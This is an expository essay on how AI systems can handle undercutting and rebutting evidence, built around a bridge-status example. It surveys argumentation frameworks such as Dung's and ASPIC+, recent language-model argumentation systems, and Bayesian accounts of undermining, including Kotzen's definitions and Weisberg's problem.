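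*Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies similar bookkeeping to conversations with language models. Its verifier records which claims depend on which. When someone withdraws a claim, the verifier follows these links and removes exactly that claim and its dependents. The proof of this covers only recorded links. If the model worked out the travel time from the bridge being open and nobody recorded the link, the travel time survives when "the bridge is open" is withdrawn. The verifier also has no operation for reactivating a weakened or abandoned claim. If the notice about the freeze turned out to concern another page, Doyle's system would restore "the bridge is open" automatically, but here someone would have to enter the claim again.

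### Dung's frameworks

A Dung framework, introduced by Phan Minh Dung in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. A set of arguments S defends an argument X if every argument that attacks X is attacked by some member of S. S is a complete extension if no member attacks itself or another member and S contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.

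In a finite framework, a simple procedure finds it:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Discard every argument that an accepted argument attacks, together with its attacks.
3. Accept any argument that now has no attackers, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

Any argument the procedure neither accepts nor rejects is undecided. In Pollock's swan example, the procedure reinstates the argument from the sightings, as his own rules do. In the weather example, Jones's and Smith's reports contradict each other, so the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from and the grounded extension contains neither report.

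A preferred extension is a complete extension that is not contained in any larger one. There can be several, just as there can be several markings in Pollock's later method. A cautious reasoner accepts only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument*, explain that Pollock's first method, from 1987, matches Dung's grounded extension as long as no argument defeats itself. His later method, from the mid-1990s, matches the preferred extensions.

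The choice matters when sources discredit one another. Suppose Albert and Donald contradict each other about whether a suspect hit a victim. If Albert and Bob also call each other unreliable, some preferred extensions include Donald's account and others don't, so a cautious reasoner should not accept it. Now suppose instead that Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable and Carole calls Albert unreliable. No preferred extension can then include Albert's account, so the reasoner accepts Donald's. Pollock came to think that the number of people in a circle of accusations should not make this difference, and he revised his method again in 2009. Trevor Bench-Capon, another argumentation theorist, disagrees because he considers circles with an odd number of people paradoxes and those with an even number dilemmas. The grounded extension leaves Donald's account undecided in both cases,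 which seems better for an assistant whose sources discredit each other.

A drawback of Dung's simplification is that the diagram does not show why one argument attacks another. The notice about the freeze attacks the argument from the status page, which does not attack it back, whereas the driver's argument and the page's argument attack each other. But if the assistant trusts the driver more than the page, whoever draws the diagram will leave out the page's attack on the driver. Both diagrams then have one arrow from an accepted argument to a discarded one, although the assistant should report a closure only in the driver's case.

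The example of the cyclist's post has the same gap. The driver's argument should attack the cyclist's, and the notice should not, but a program couldn't work this out from the diagram, which doesn't show what each argument concludes or how it reaches that conclusion.

### Three places to attack

ASPIC+ restores that information. It grew out of a European research project from 2004 to 2007. A designer supplies premises and inference rules, and a program builds every argument they allow and works out which arguments attack which. The result is a Dung framework, from which the program computes the extension as before.

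Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, distinguish axioms, which no argument can attack, from ordinary premises, which are uncertain. They also distinguish strict rules, which are deductive, from defeasible ones. Each defeasible rule can have a name, which is a sentence stating that the rule applies. ASPIC+ represents undercutting as an argument that concludes the rule does not apply.

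| Attack | What the attacker concludes | Example against "the page lists the bridge as open, so it is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise is false | The assistant read the entry for another bridge |
| Undercutting | A defeasible rule does not apply here | The page has been frozen since Monday |
| Rebutting | Something inferred by a defeasible rule is false | A driver has just seen barriers |

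An attack on one step is also an attack on every argument that builds on that step. In ASPIC+, the conclusion of a strict step cannot be attacked directly, which can make ordinary disagreement look awkward. Suppose "the bridge is open to lorries" follows strictly from "the bridge is open to all traffic". If a user says "it's closed to lorries", ASPIC+ does not treat this as a direct attack on the conclusion. The program must first infer that "the bridge is not open to all traffic" and use that to attack the earlier claim. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, cite such results as a reason to allow broader kinds of rebuttal.

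Some theorists think undercutting needs no category of its own. They would make the rule about the page strict and add a premise, "the page is working normally". The freeze would then undermine that premise, much as it does in Doyle's system. This gives the right answer for the frozen page but works less well for the driver. If the bridge is closed and the page lists it as open, it follows strictly that the page is not working normally, and the assistant might then distrust the page's entries for every other bridge.

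Prakken and Horty object more generally to theories with only strict rules. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These claims are consistent, but a theory with only strict rules has to locate the conflict in the premises. A theory with defeasible rules can include all the premises and leave open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

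### When an attack succeeds

ASPIC+ lets a designer rank arguments by strength. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the part of the argument it targets is strictly stronger than the attacking argument. If the agency's page is much more reliable than the driver, the argument based on the driver's report attacks the argument based on the page but does not defeat it.

The ranking can depend on an argument's last rule or on its weakest step. In an example from Modgil and Prakken, a person was born in Scotland, which suggests that they are Scottish, and Scots usually like whisky. The person also loves fitness, and fitness lovers usually do not like whisky. Suppose the rule about Scots is stronger than the rule about fitness lovers, but the evidence that the person is Scottish is weak. The last-link principle compares only the final rules, so the person probably likes whisky. The weakest-link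 principle takes account of every uncertain step, including the weak evidence that the person is Scottish, so they probably do not like whisky. Modgil and Prakken report arguments for using last-link with legal rules and weakest-link with evidence. An assistant that reads about the status page on a travel blog should use weakest-link, because the blog may have misreported a reliable page.

Undercutting attacks are exempt from preference comparisons and always succeed. The usual defence is that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference. If the red lamps are on, it makes no sense to ask whether the object looks red strongly enough to overcome them. In the later versions of Pollock's system, however, as Prakken and Horty describe them, an undercutter, like a rebutter, succeeds only if it is at least as strong as its target.

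A calculation shows that both rules go wrong. Suppose the page is right 99 per cent of the time when it is live, and the bridge is as likely to be closed as open when the page is frozen. If a fairly trustworthy notice makes it 80 per cent likely that the page is frozen, the probability that the bridge is open is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 60 per cent. If the only evidence of a freeze is a rumour that makes it 5 per cent likely, the probability that the bridge is open is about 97 per cent.

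| Evidence of a freeze | Probability that the bridge is open | With the exemption | With a strength test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (80 per cent) | About 60 per cent | 50 per cent: the page loses all its support | 99 per cent: the notice has no effect |
| Rumour (5 per cent) | About 97 per cent | 50 per cent: the page loses all its support | 99 per cent: the rumour has no effect |

The last column uses the percentages as strengths, so an argument at 80 is too weak to defeat one at 99. The exemption comes closer for the notice, and the strength test comes closer for the rumour.

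ASPIC+ can do better if the designer has it compare the strength of arguments about whether the page is frozen. "The page is frozen" is itself a conclusion drawn from the notice or the rumour, so other arguments can rebut it. The designer can add a defeasible rule that official pages are normally up to date, and rank it above rumours and below official notices. The notice then establishes that the page is frozen but the rumour doesn't, so the undercutting attack succeeds only when it is based on the notice.

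So the exemption is justified for the step from "the page is frozen" to "don't rely on the page", where the page's usual accuracy is irrelevant. The exemption is dangerous if the record contains no default reasons to trust sources, because an unsupported accusation is then enough to discredit any source, as it is under Pollock's unweighted rules. Even with those defaults, the framework cannot represent the difference between 60 per cent and 50 per cent.

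### The bridge, step by step

To run the bridge example, the assistant needs five defeasible rules:

- **Page:** if the page lists the bridge as open, it is open.
- **Copy:** if a saved copy shows that the "open" entry was for another bridge, the page does not list this bridge as open.
- **Driver:** if a driver reports barriers, the bridge is closed.
- **Notice:** if the agency announces that the page froze on Monday, the Page rule does not apply.
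- **Correction:** if the agency then explains that its announcement was about a different page, the Notice rule does not apply.

The assistant's reading of the page is an ordinary premise. The other rules start from information supplied by the driver, the agency and the saved copy. Nobody disputes that these sources supplied it, so those premises are axioms. We also assume that the page and the driver are equally trustworthy, and that the saved copy is better evidence than the assistant's first reading.

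When the page is the only evidence, nothing attacks the Page argument, so the grounded extension contains "the bridge is open". The saved copy undermines that argument's premise. The first reading also contradicts the copy, but its attack fails because it is weaker. The procedure accepts the Copy argument first, then discards the Page argument and its premise.

The driver's report contradicts the Page argument's conclusion but not its premise. The Page and Driver arguments attack each other with equal strength, so both attacks succeed and the procedure can accept neither argument. If the driver were more trustworthy, the Page argument's attack would fail, and the procedure would accept "the bridge is closed".

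The notice also does not attack the premise. Because nothing attacks the Notice argument, the procedure accepts it immediately and discards the inference from the listing. No argument then remains for either conclusion about the bridge.

The combinations are more interesting. In the table, the Page argument is always present, and the second and third columns leave out the premises.

| Added to the page | Accepted first | Accepted next | Verdict on the bridge |
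|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Page | Nothing | Open |
| Copy | Copy | Nothing | None |
| Driver | Nothing | Nothing | None: page and driver tie |
| Notice | Notice | Nothing | None |
| Notice and Driver | Notice | Driver | Closed |
| Notice and Correction | Correction | Page | Open |
| Notice, Driver and Correction | Correction | Nothing | None: page and driver tie |

When the page and the driver are tied, learning about the freeze should lead the assistant to say that the bridge is closed. The notice is not itself evidence of a closure, but it removes the only argument against the driver. An assistant that had stored only "undecided" from the tie, without the two arguments behind it, could not reach this conclusion.

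Nothing attacks the Correction argument, so the procedure accepts it and discards the Notice argument. The Page argument then has no attackers left, so the procedure reinstates its conclusion that the bridge is open. If the driver has also reported barriers, the correction only restores the tie between the driver's report and the page.

A working assistant's record would also contain many unrelated arguments, which can interfere with each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the record includes the weather reports from Jones and Smith, a strict rule can combine "it is raining" and "it is not raining" into an argument that the bridge is closed. That argument would be undecided, like the reports it came from, but its attack would be enough to make the Page argument undecided too, even though the weather reports have nothing to do with the bridge.

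Theorists therefore require that unrelated bodies of information not affect each other's conclusions, and that accepted conclusions be consistent and include whatever follows strictly from them. Cramer and Friese set out five such conditions and argue that earlier versions of ASPIC had to give something up to meet them all. One version met all five by ignoring undercutting attacks and using only the grounded extension. For another, Cramer and Friese found an error in the proof that strict consequences of accepted conclusions are also accepted. Their own version satisfies all five with both rebutting and undercutting attacks, under a form of preferred semantics. This result came three decades after Dung's paper, so a home-made argument engine that hastily adds undercutting to its handling of rebuttals deserves some suspicion.

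### Language models that supply the arguments

These engines need premises, rules and attacks as input, so someone has to translate a user's sentences into that form. Designers used to do this by hand. Language models can now do it automatically, but they introduce new kinds of mistakes.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models*, use the language model to generate the arguments as well. Their ArgLLMs build a graph of arguments for and against a claim, give each argument a numerical starting strength, and apply a fixed formula to compute the claim's final strength. The main attraction is that a person can inspect the graph and contest any part of it. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, built a web application for doing this.

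The result depends heavily on where an objection goes in the graph. DF-QuAD, a common formula for such graphs, uses the difference *d* between the combined strength of an argument's attackers and that of its supporters. If the attackers are stronger, the formula multiplies the argument's starting strength by 1 − *d*. If the supporters are stronger, it moves the starting strength a fraction *d* of the way towards 1.

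Suppose the claim "the bridge is open" starts with a strength of 0.5, the status page's support for it has a strength of 0.8, and the objection that the page is frozen has a strength of 0.9. If the objection attacks the claim, it outweighs the support by 0.1, and the claim falls to 0.45. A system that treats anything below 0.5 as false will answer that the bridge is closed. If the objection attacks the page's argument instead, that argument falls to 0.08 and the claim rises only to 0.54. The second placement is correct. In a graph only one level deep, every argument attaches directly to the claim, so the system can't use the second placement and treats undercutting evidence as rebutting evidence.

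The gains in accuracy are modest so far. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) compares one-level ArgLLMs with the bare model they run on. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, four versions scored between 0.963 and 0.974 on a measure of how well they ranked the options, against 0.958 for the bare model. All four did slightly worse than the bare model on the other measure of quality, and they needed roughly five times as much input text. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) also object that systems of this kind handle only predefined yes-or-no choices and that a correction affects only the case at hand, so a user who explains that the page is frozen may have to explain it again in the next case. Their alternative, ArgEval, is meant to let people contest the decision logic itself. It used far less text in the same comparison, but usually scored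 lower.

LLM-ASPIC+, by Fang and colleagues, gives the engine a more structured record. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's language model does the initial interpretation and reasoning, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts. This division of labour makes sense, since even the best model tested on ArgGYM's benchmark of ASPIC+ problems fully solved only 82.4 per cent of them. But the engine cannot correct a rule that the language model got wrong.

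Suppose a user writes, "Don't trust that page, it's been stuck since Monday," and the model translates this as "if the page is frozen, the bridge is closed". ASPIC+ will treat the message as a rebuttal. If the two arguments are equally strong, the assistant will suspend judgement, which looks correct, so nobody will notice the mistake until the cyclist's post arrives. The mistranslated argument also attacks the post, so the assistant will not accept good evidence that the bridge was open this morning. A test that checks only whether a system withdraws its first answer will miss this error.

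Feedback from the solver catches some translation mistakes. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have a language model translate problems into answer set programming, a formal language for rules with exceptions. The solver returns structured feedback, and the model revises its translation. This helps when a program doesn't run or produces an obvious conflict. But the rule "if the page is frozen, the bridge is closed" runs without errors, and only someone who knows what the user meant can see that it is wrong.

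A graph's structure matters more than its labels. *GroundWork* (2026) uses a single label, "rebuts", for challenges to a claim, to the evidence for it and to the warrant, which is the statement that justifies inferring the claim from the evidence. A program could still recover the kind of attack from the arrow's target, because an arrow that ends at the warrant is an undercutting attack whatever its label. But the model may again draw the arrow to the claim by mistake, because people usually voice doubts about a source in the middle of an argument about the claim.

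### Repairing explanations and revising beliefs

New evidence can also arrive after a model has explained its answer. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) is motivated by the problem that such explanations often do not match the model's actual reasoning. It represents an explanation as a Dung framework and checks it under grounded and preferred semantics. When new evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, ARGUS looks for the smallest change to the framework that gives the arguments their required status.

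Minimal change is a sensible aim because it stops a model from rewriting its whole explanation whenever one detail changes, but it does not determine which change is right. Suppose the assistant has to stop accepting "the bridge is open". It could add an argument that the page is frozen, with one arrow to the old argument, or an argument that the bridge is closed, if that argument is stronger. These repairs can have the same shape in a Dung framework, so counting edits would not distinguish them. Someone also has to decide what status the conclusion should have, which is most of the problem in the bridge example. Even a consistent repair would not show that the new explanation matches the model's reasoning any better than the old one did.

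CHAL, the debate system in Giovannelli and Kent's *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), comes closest to a modern truth maintenance system. Several language-model agents each keep a structured record of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims leading up to a thesis. The design draws on ASPIC+'s catalogue of attacks, so it treats challenges to an inference differently from challenges to a conclusion. Agents challenge each other's records and defend their own, and a separate language model decides each exchange. An agent that loses an exchange must weaken some part of its record. CHAL then works upwards from the change and adjusts the strength of whatever depends on it.

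The rule for these adjustments is that no item may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. When an agent retracts an item, CHAL sets its strength to zero and leaves it out of later calculations, so retracting a claim's weakest support can raise the limit on the claim's strength. Suppose "the bridge is open" depends on the page's listing, with strength 0.9, and on the assumption that the page is live, with strength 0.8. The claim can be no stronger than 0.8. If the agent learns that the page is frozen and retracts the assumption, only the listing counts, and the limit rises to 0.9. The agent could still choose to weaken the claim, but the rule doesn't require it. Doyle's system avoided this problem because each justification specified which beliefs it needed together.

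The thesis has a similar problem. CHAL computes its strength as the average strength of the *n* active claims, multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). Three claims with strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give the thesis a strength of 0.5. If the agent retracts the weakest claim, the thesis's strength rises to 0.6. The agents aim to make the thesis as strong as possible, so they have an incentive to abandon weak claims. This is often reasonable, but a rise in the thesis's strength is not evidence that it is true.

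Giovannelli and Kent chose questions without agreed answers, where they think debate is most useful, so their experiments don't measure accuracy. In one experiment, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists. Each type of adjudicator judged ten debates of five rounds. The Empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic or balanced logic with ethics. The Supernaturalist did better with similar arguments when the adjudicator scored only ethics. What an agent in CHAL has to withdraw depends on the adjudicator's standards as well as the structure of the record.

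### Does the computation help?

The best test of an argumentation framework would keep the evidence fixed and vary whether the model receives the computed result. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) comes close to this. Its system retrieves evidence about a claim, builds a framework from it and computes the grounded extension. If the extension leaves out some of the evidence, a language model receives all of the evidence with credibility scores and a note of which items survived. Otherwise, the system uses an ordinary model with retrieved evidence.

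This beat the ordinary model in all six comparisons, on three benchmarks with either five or ten pieces of evidence per claim. The gains were 0.17 percentage points in both comparisons on CONFACT, 1.5 and 2.5 points on AVeriTeC, and about 3.1 and 1 on DeepFact-Bench. On CONFACT, though, the model did slightly better with no retrieved evidence. Some of the improvement may come from the credibility scores, which the model received along with the results of the computation.

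The CONFACT results are more encouraging when broken down by whether the grounded extension excluded any evidence. The argument-based method beat another retrieval baseline by 8.5 points when some evidence was excluded, and by 2.5 points when all of it was included. Claims with conflicting evidence may differ from the rest in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if the computation were useful. The smaller gain also shows why missed attacks matter. When the translation fails to register that one source discredits another, both sources end up in the extension, and telling the final model that all of its evidence survived gives it no useful information.

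*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) organises a discussion among several language-model experts into a graph, then checks what the decision depends on by removing one argument at a time and recomputing the outcome. When the experts initially disagreed, the system corrected wrong answers more often than it introduced new errors. In the bridge example, removing the status page's argument should leave the assistant without a verdict unless another source supports one. If the recomputed answer is "closed" and no source has reported a closure, the graph has turned doubt about the page into evidence that the bridge is closed.

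## The probabilistic view: both kinds as changes in the weight of evidence

An argument framework sorts conclusions into accepted, rejected and undecided. These categories are too coarse to capture the effect of a faint rumour that the status page has frozen, which should make an assistant slightly less confident that the bridge is open. Bayesians, who hold that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, can treat such cases naturally. On their view, the assistant needs a credence that the bridge is open and a rule for changing it, and the same rule covers both the frozen page and the driver who saw barriers.

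### The bridge in numbers

The rule is easiest to state using odds. A credence of 0.6 in "open" means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the bridge is open, divided by its probability if the bridge is closed. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A credence equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose the assistant's credence that the bridge is open is 0.6 before it checks anything. A live page lists the bridge as open 90 per cent of the time when the bridge is open and 10 per cent of the time when it is closed, so an "open" listing has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds from 1.5 to 13.5 and the credence to about 0.93.

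If the page is frozen and Monday's status is not evidence about Thursday's, the listing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence returns to 0.6. A driver's report of barriers is more probable if the bridge is closed than if it is open, so its ratio is below 1.

| Evidence | Odds on "open" | Credence in "open" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Live page lists "open" (ratio 9) | 13.5 | 0.93 |
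| Frozen page lists "open" (ratio 1) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Live page, and a driver's contrary report (ratio 1/9) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Live page, and a more reliable driver's contrary report (ratio 1/27) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Page with a 50 per cent chance of being frozen on "open" | 2.59 | 0.72 |

The ratio in the last row uses chances averaged over live and frozen pages. If the bridge is open, the chance of seeing "open" is 0.9 on a live page and 1 on a frozen one, so the average is 0.95. If the bridge is closed, the chances are 0.1 and 1, so the average is 0.55. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.55, or about 1.73.

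The listing is also evidence about whether the page is frozen. A page frozen on "open" always shows "open", whereas a live page would show it only 58 per cent of the time. After reading the listing, the assistant should therefore raise its credence that the page is frozen from 50 to 63 per cent. Using these updated chances to weight the two credences, 0.93 if the page is live and 0.6 if it is frozen, gives 0.72. A simple average gives 0.77, which is correct if 50 per cent is already the chance of a freeze given the listing. A warning that a page "has a 50 per cent chance of being frozen" can mean the chance before or after taking the listing into account.

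### How far the credence should move

An undercutting defeater that removes all of a source's support returns the credence to the level the other evidence supports. For a bridge that is open on 95 per cent of days, that level is 0.95. Dropping to 0.5 would treat the freeze as strong evidence that the bridge is closed.

The other evidence may point towards "closed". Suppose the live page and the driver's report have cancelled out, leaving a credence of 0.6, and the assistant then learns that the page is frozen. Without the page's support, the driver's report lowers the credence to 0.14, which matches the argument frameworks' result of "closed".

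Two assistants can therefore have the same credence and be right to respond differently to the same discovery. In the next table, both assistants start with a credence of 0.6. One knows that its page is frozen, and the other has a live page that conflicts with what a driver says.

| Later discovery | Assistant with the frozen page | Assistant with page and driver |
|---|---|---|
| The page was live all along | 0.93 | 0.6 |
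| The driver was on another bridge | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| The page is frozen | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| A cyclist reports crossing (ratio 4) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The cyclist's report has the same effect on both assistants if it is independent of the other sources. The assistants would respond differently only to news about the page or the driver. If the driver's sighting deserves more weight because it is more recent, its ratio should have been below 1/9 from the start, which would have put the second assistant's credence below 0.6.

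A source can also be evidence for the opposite of what it shows. Suppose a software fault makes the page swap its labels, so that it usually shows "open" when the bridge is closed. The listing now has a ratio of 1/9, and the credence falls to 0.14. News of the fault is not evidence about the bridge by itself, but together with the listing it is a reason to believe "closed", so it does more than undercut. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Dancy's view that giving people pleasure normally counts in favour of an act, but counts against it if what they enjoy is the suffering of others.

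An assistant should conclude the opposite of what a source says only if it has evidence that the source does worse than chance. Most warnings about unreliable websites suggest only that the sites' claims are poor evidence.

### How much a source should count

The same approach works for questions with more than two answers. Suppose the agency will reopen the bridge on one of *k* days, and a source names one of them. The source is right with probability *r*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the other *k* − 1 days.

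Suppose the source names Friday. If Friday is correct, the probability that the source names it is *r*. If another day is correct, the source errs with probability 1 − *r*, and its error falls on Friday one time in *k* − 1. The probability that it names Friday is then (1 − *r*)/(*k* − 1). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

(*k* − 1)*r*/(1 − *r*)

Since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the source shifts the log-odds of Friday by

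log((*k* − 1)*r*/(1 − *r*))

The shift is zero when *r* = 1/*k*, which is the accuracy of blind guessing. With two options, a source that is right 40 per cent of the time is evidence against its own answer. With four options, a source with the same accuracy has a ratio of 2, so its answer deserves some weight even though it is usually wrong. A warning that a source is "wrong more often than not" can therefore call for opposite responses, depending on the number of options.

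If all the options start out equally likely, the assistant's final credence in the source's answer equals the source's reliability, *r*. Otherwise it also depends on the assistant's earlier credences. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 in Friday, and a source that is right 70 per cent of the time names Saturday, the only other option. The odds on Friday fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, which leaves a credence of 0.79 in Friday. An assistant that adopted the source's reliability as its credence would switch to Saturday and discard its earlier evidence. Experimenters use the formula as a standard for how far language models should change their credences.

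The assumption that errors spread evenly can greatly affect the ratio. With four options and *r* = 0.7, the formula gives a ratio of 7. But if the source names Friday whenever it errs, perhaps because Friday is the date in an old press release, the ratio when it names Friday is only 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3.

Uncertainty about *r* makes repeated answers weaker evidence. Suppose a source is equally likely to be a careful one, right 90 per cent of the time, or one that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. One answer has a ratio of about 2.3. If the source gives the same answer twice, and its errors are independent, squaring that ratio would suggest a combined ratio of about 5.4. The correct figure is about 4.1, because both answers may have come from the coin flipper. If the source repeats its mistakes, the second answer adds even less evidence.

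### Kotzen's definitions

A defeater can undercut evidence without lowering the credence in the conclusion. Suppose an engineer on the bridge writes that the page is frozen and that traffic is flowing past her. The listing no longer supports "open", but her own observation does. If that observation also has a ratio of 9, the credence stays at 0.93. The assistant should still stop citing the page, because her message undercuts it.

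The philosopher Matthew Kotzen gives a formal account of undercutting that allows for this. Let E be the listing, H the claim that the bridge is open, and K everything else the assistant knows. A further piece of information D undercuts E's support for H if E supports H less strongly given K and D than given K alone. The freeze reduces the listing's ratio from 9 to 1, so it undercuts that support. The driver's report leaves the ratio at 9 and is itself evidence against H.

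Kotzen uses the philosopher Jim Pryor's term "opposing" for this second type of defeater, instead of "rebutting". In Pryor's *Problems for Credulism* (2013), Ernie says that the pet Precious is a bird, which supports the claim that Precious can fly. Orna says that Precious is a dog, which opposes that claim.

The definition of undercutting depends on how one measures support. One measure is the likelihood ratio, and another is the difference that the evidence makes to the credence. On its own, the live page raises the credence from 0.6 to 0.93, a gain of 0.33. If the more reliable driver has already reported barriers, the page raises it from 0.05 to 0.33, a gain of 0.28. By the difference measure, the driver's report undercuts the page, although it has nothing to do with how the page works. Kotzen accepts that if there is no single correct measure of support, there is no single correct notion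 of undercutting. The likelihood ratio is the better measure for an assistant deciding whether to stop trusting a page, because independent evidence about the bridge does not change the ratio.

Some information both rebuts and undercuts, such as the news that a storm shut the bridge and froze the page. In Kotzen's example, someone sees evidence that Ada is a morally good person, then learns that Ada secretly drugged their coffee. If the drug causes hallucinations, the news counts against Ada's goodness and also undercuts the visual evidence. If the drug sharpens vision, the news only counts against her goodness.

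The account also covers what Kotzen calls bidirectional defeat, in which two pieces of evidence each support a conclusion separately but count against it together. Suppose a bridge has two signal lamps. A green light on either one usually means that the bridge is open, but both show green only during a system test, when the bridge is closed. If a program gave each green lamp a fixed positive weight and added the weights, two green lamps would make it more confident that the bridge is open, when it should conclude that the bridge is closed.

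Kotzen's definition counts redundant evidence as undercut. If a navigation app copies the status page, the app's listing no longer supports "open" once the assistant has read the page, so the page undercuts the app. But the app may be copying the page perfectly, and an assistant that noticed only the loss of support might wrongly tell the user that the app was faulty.

### Weisberg's problem

In the bridge example, the assistant's evidence is the statement "the page lists the bridge as open". In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that standard Bayesian rules fail when a belief comes directly from experience and later evidence undermines that experience.

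The best-known rule, conditionalization, applies when someone becomes certain of a statement B. The new credence in any other statement A is then the old credence in A given B. Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to experiences that leave a person uncertain, such as a glimpse of a cloth in poor light. The experience sets a new credence in B, and the credence in A becomes a weighted average:

new P(A) = old P(A given B) × new P(B) + old P(A given not-B) × new P(not-B)

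The same formula works for any partition, which is a list of possibilities exactly one of which is true. Jeffrey's rule changes the credence in each possibility, but not the credence in any other claim given that possibility. Philosophers call this property rigidity.

Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* illustrates the difficulty with Sabeen, who looks at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90 per cent confident that the lighting is normal. Otherwise it is trick lighting, which can make the cube look red or green whatever its real colour. The cube looks red, and her credence that it is red rises to 95 per cent. Then she sees that the lighting is trick lighting, so her credence should return to 50 per cent.

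Suppose she responded to the look of the cube by applying Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "green". Before looking, she gave trick lighting a 10 per cent chance conditional on either colour. Jeffrey's rule leaves these conditional credences unchanged (a property called rigidity), so the lighting and the colour remain independent in her credences. Learning about the trick light therefore leaves her credence in "red" at 0.95.

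The assistant at the bridge avoids the problem because it updates on the listing. "Frozen" and "open" become dependent only when it reads the page. With an even chance of a freeze, its credence in "open" is 0.72 after it reads the listing and falls to 0.6 if it then learns that the page is frozen. Sabeen could similarly update on "the cube looks red", and Gallow agrees that this gives the right result for the lighting. But the same problem arises for "the cube looks red" if she then learns that someone may have given her a drug that makes her misjudge how things look to her. Updating on "the cube appears to look red" instead only postpones the problem.

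An AI system can face the same regress. If an assistant becomes certain that the page lists this bridge as open, no later conditionalization can reduce that certainty, even if the assistant learns that its text-extraction tool confuses neighbouring rows. A designer can avoid this by having the assistant treat the tool's output as its evidence and account for the tool's error rate, but the problem returns if something casts doubt on the record of that output.

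### The replies

Several philosophers answer that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* (Wagner 2011) argues that rigidity clearly fails for the partition Weisberg chose, and that an appropriate partition allows later defeaters to work. *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining* (Lange 2024) also defends the rule by looking for the partition that captures the direct impact of the evidence.

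*Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller 2016) shows how this can work. An experience can directly change someone's credences in several statements at once, and Jeffrey's own method then builds the partition from all combinations of those statements. Sabeen's partition should therefore include every combination of colour and lighting.

| Possibility | Before looking | After the cube looks red | After she sees the trick light |
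|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, red cube | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Normal light, green cube | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Trick light, red cube | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Trick light, green cube | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Her credence in "red" goes from 0.5 to 0.95 and back, and her credence in trick lighting stays at 0.1 until she sees the light. Jeffrey's rule is still rigid, but only with respect to the four combinations. The link between colour and lighting can change because the experience sets the new credences in the second column.

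Gallow reaches the same numbers with a new rule, on which Sabeen's evidence depends on the lighting. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the colour. Under the rule, she should conditionalize separately within each possibility and then average the results, weighted by how probable each possibility is, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

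This differs from learning "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", which would rule out only a green cube in normal light. After rescaling, Sabeen's credence in trick lighting would rise from 10 to about 18 per cent, although the trick light was no more likely to make the cube look red than green. A bookmaker could exploit this. Before she looks, Sabeen would pay $99 for a bet that returns $110 if the lighting is normal. Afterwards, whichever colour she saw, she would sell it back for $90.

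Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, points out that Gallow's rule is an instance of Jeffrey's, applied to a finer partition. Huber's main reply is that if an experience changes only the credences about colour of the person in Weisberg's example, she has no view about whether eyesight, testimony or a lapse of rationality caused the change. She therefore has no reason to think a fact about the lighting should undo it. If she has even a slight hunch that her eyesight was responsible, the partition must include more than the colours.

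Huber's reply resembles Sturgeon's claim that undercutting a belief requires a commitment about its source. It also describes a fault in software. If a camera module passes "red: 0.95" to a planning program without including the number's source, a later warning about the lighting gives the planner no reason to change the number, since nothing in its data rules out that the number came from a database.

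These replies show that Jeffrey's rule is compatible with undermining. But Weisberg objects, as Miller reports, that an updating rule should determine how an experience combines with background beliefs about optics, and here someone has to work that out to get the new credences before the rule applies. The partition also grows quickly, because almost anything might undermine an experience. Twenty possible faults and two colours give about two million combinations.

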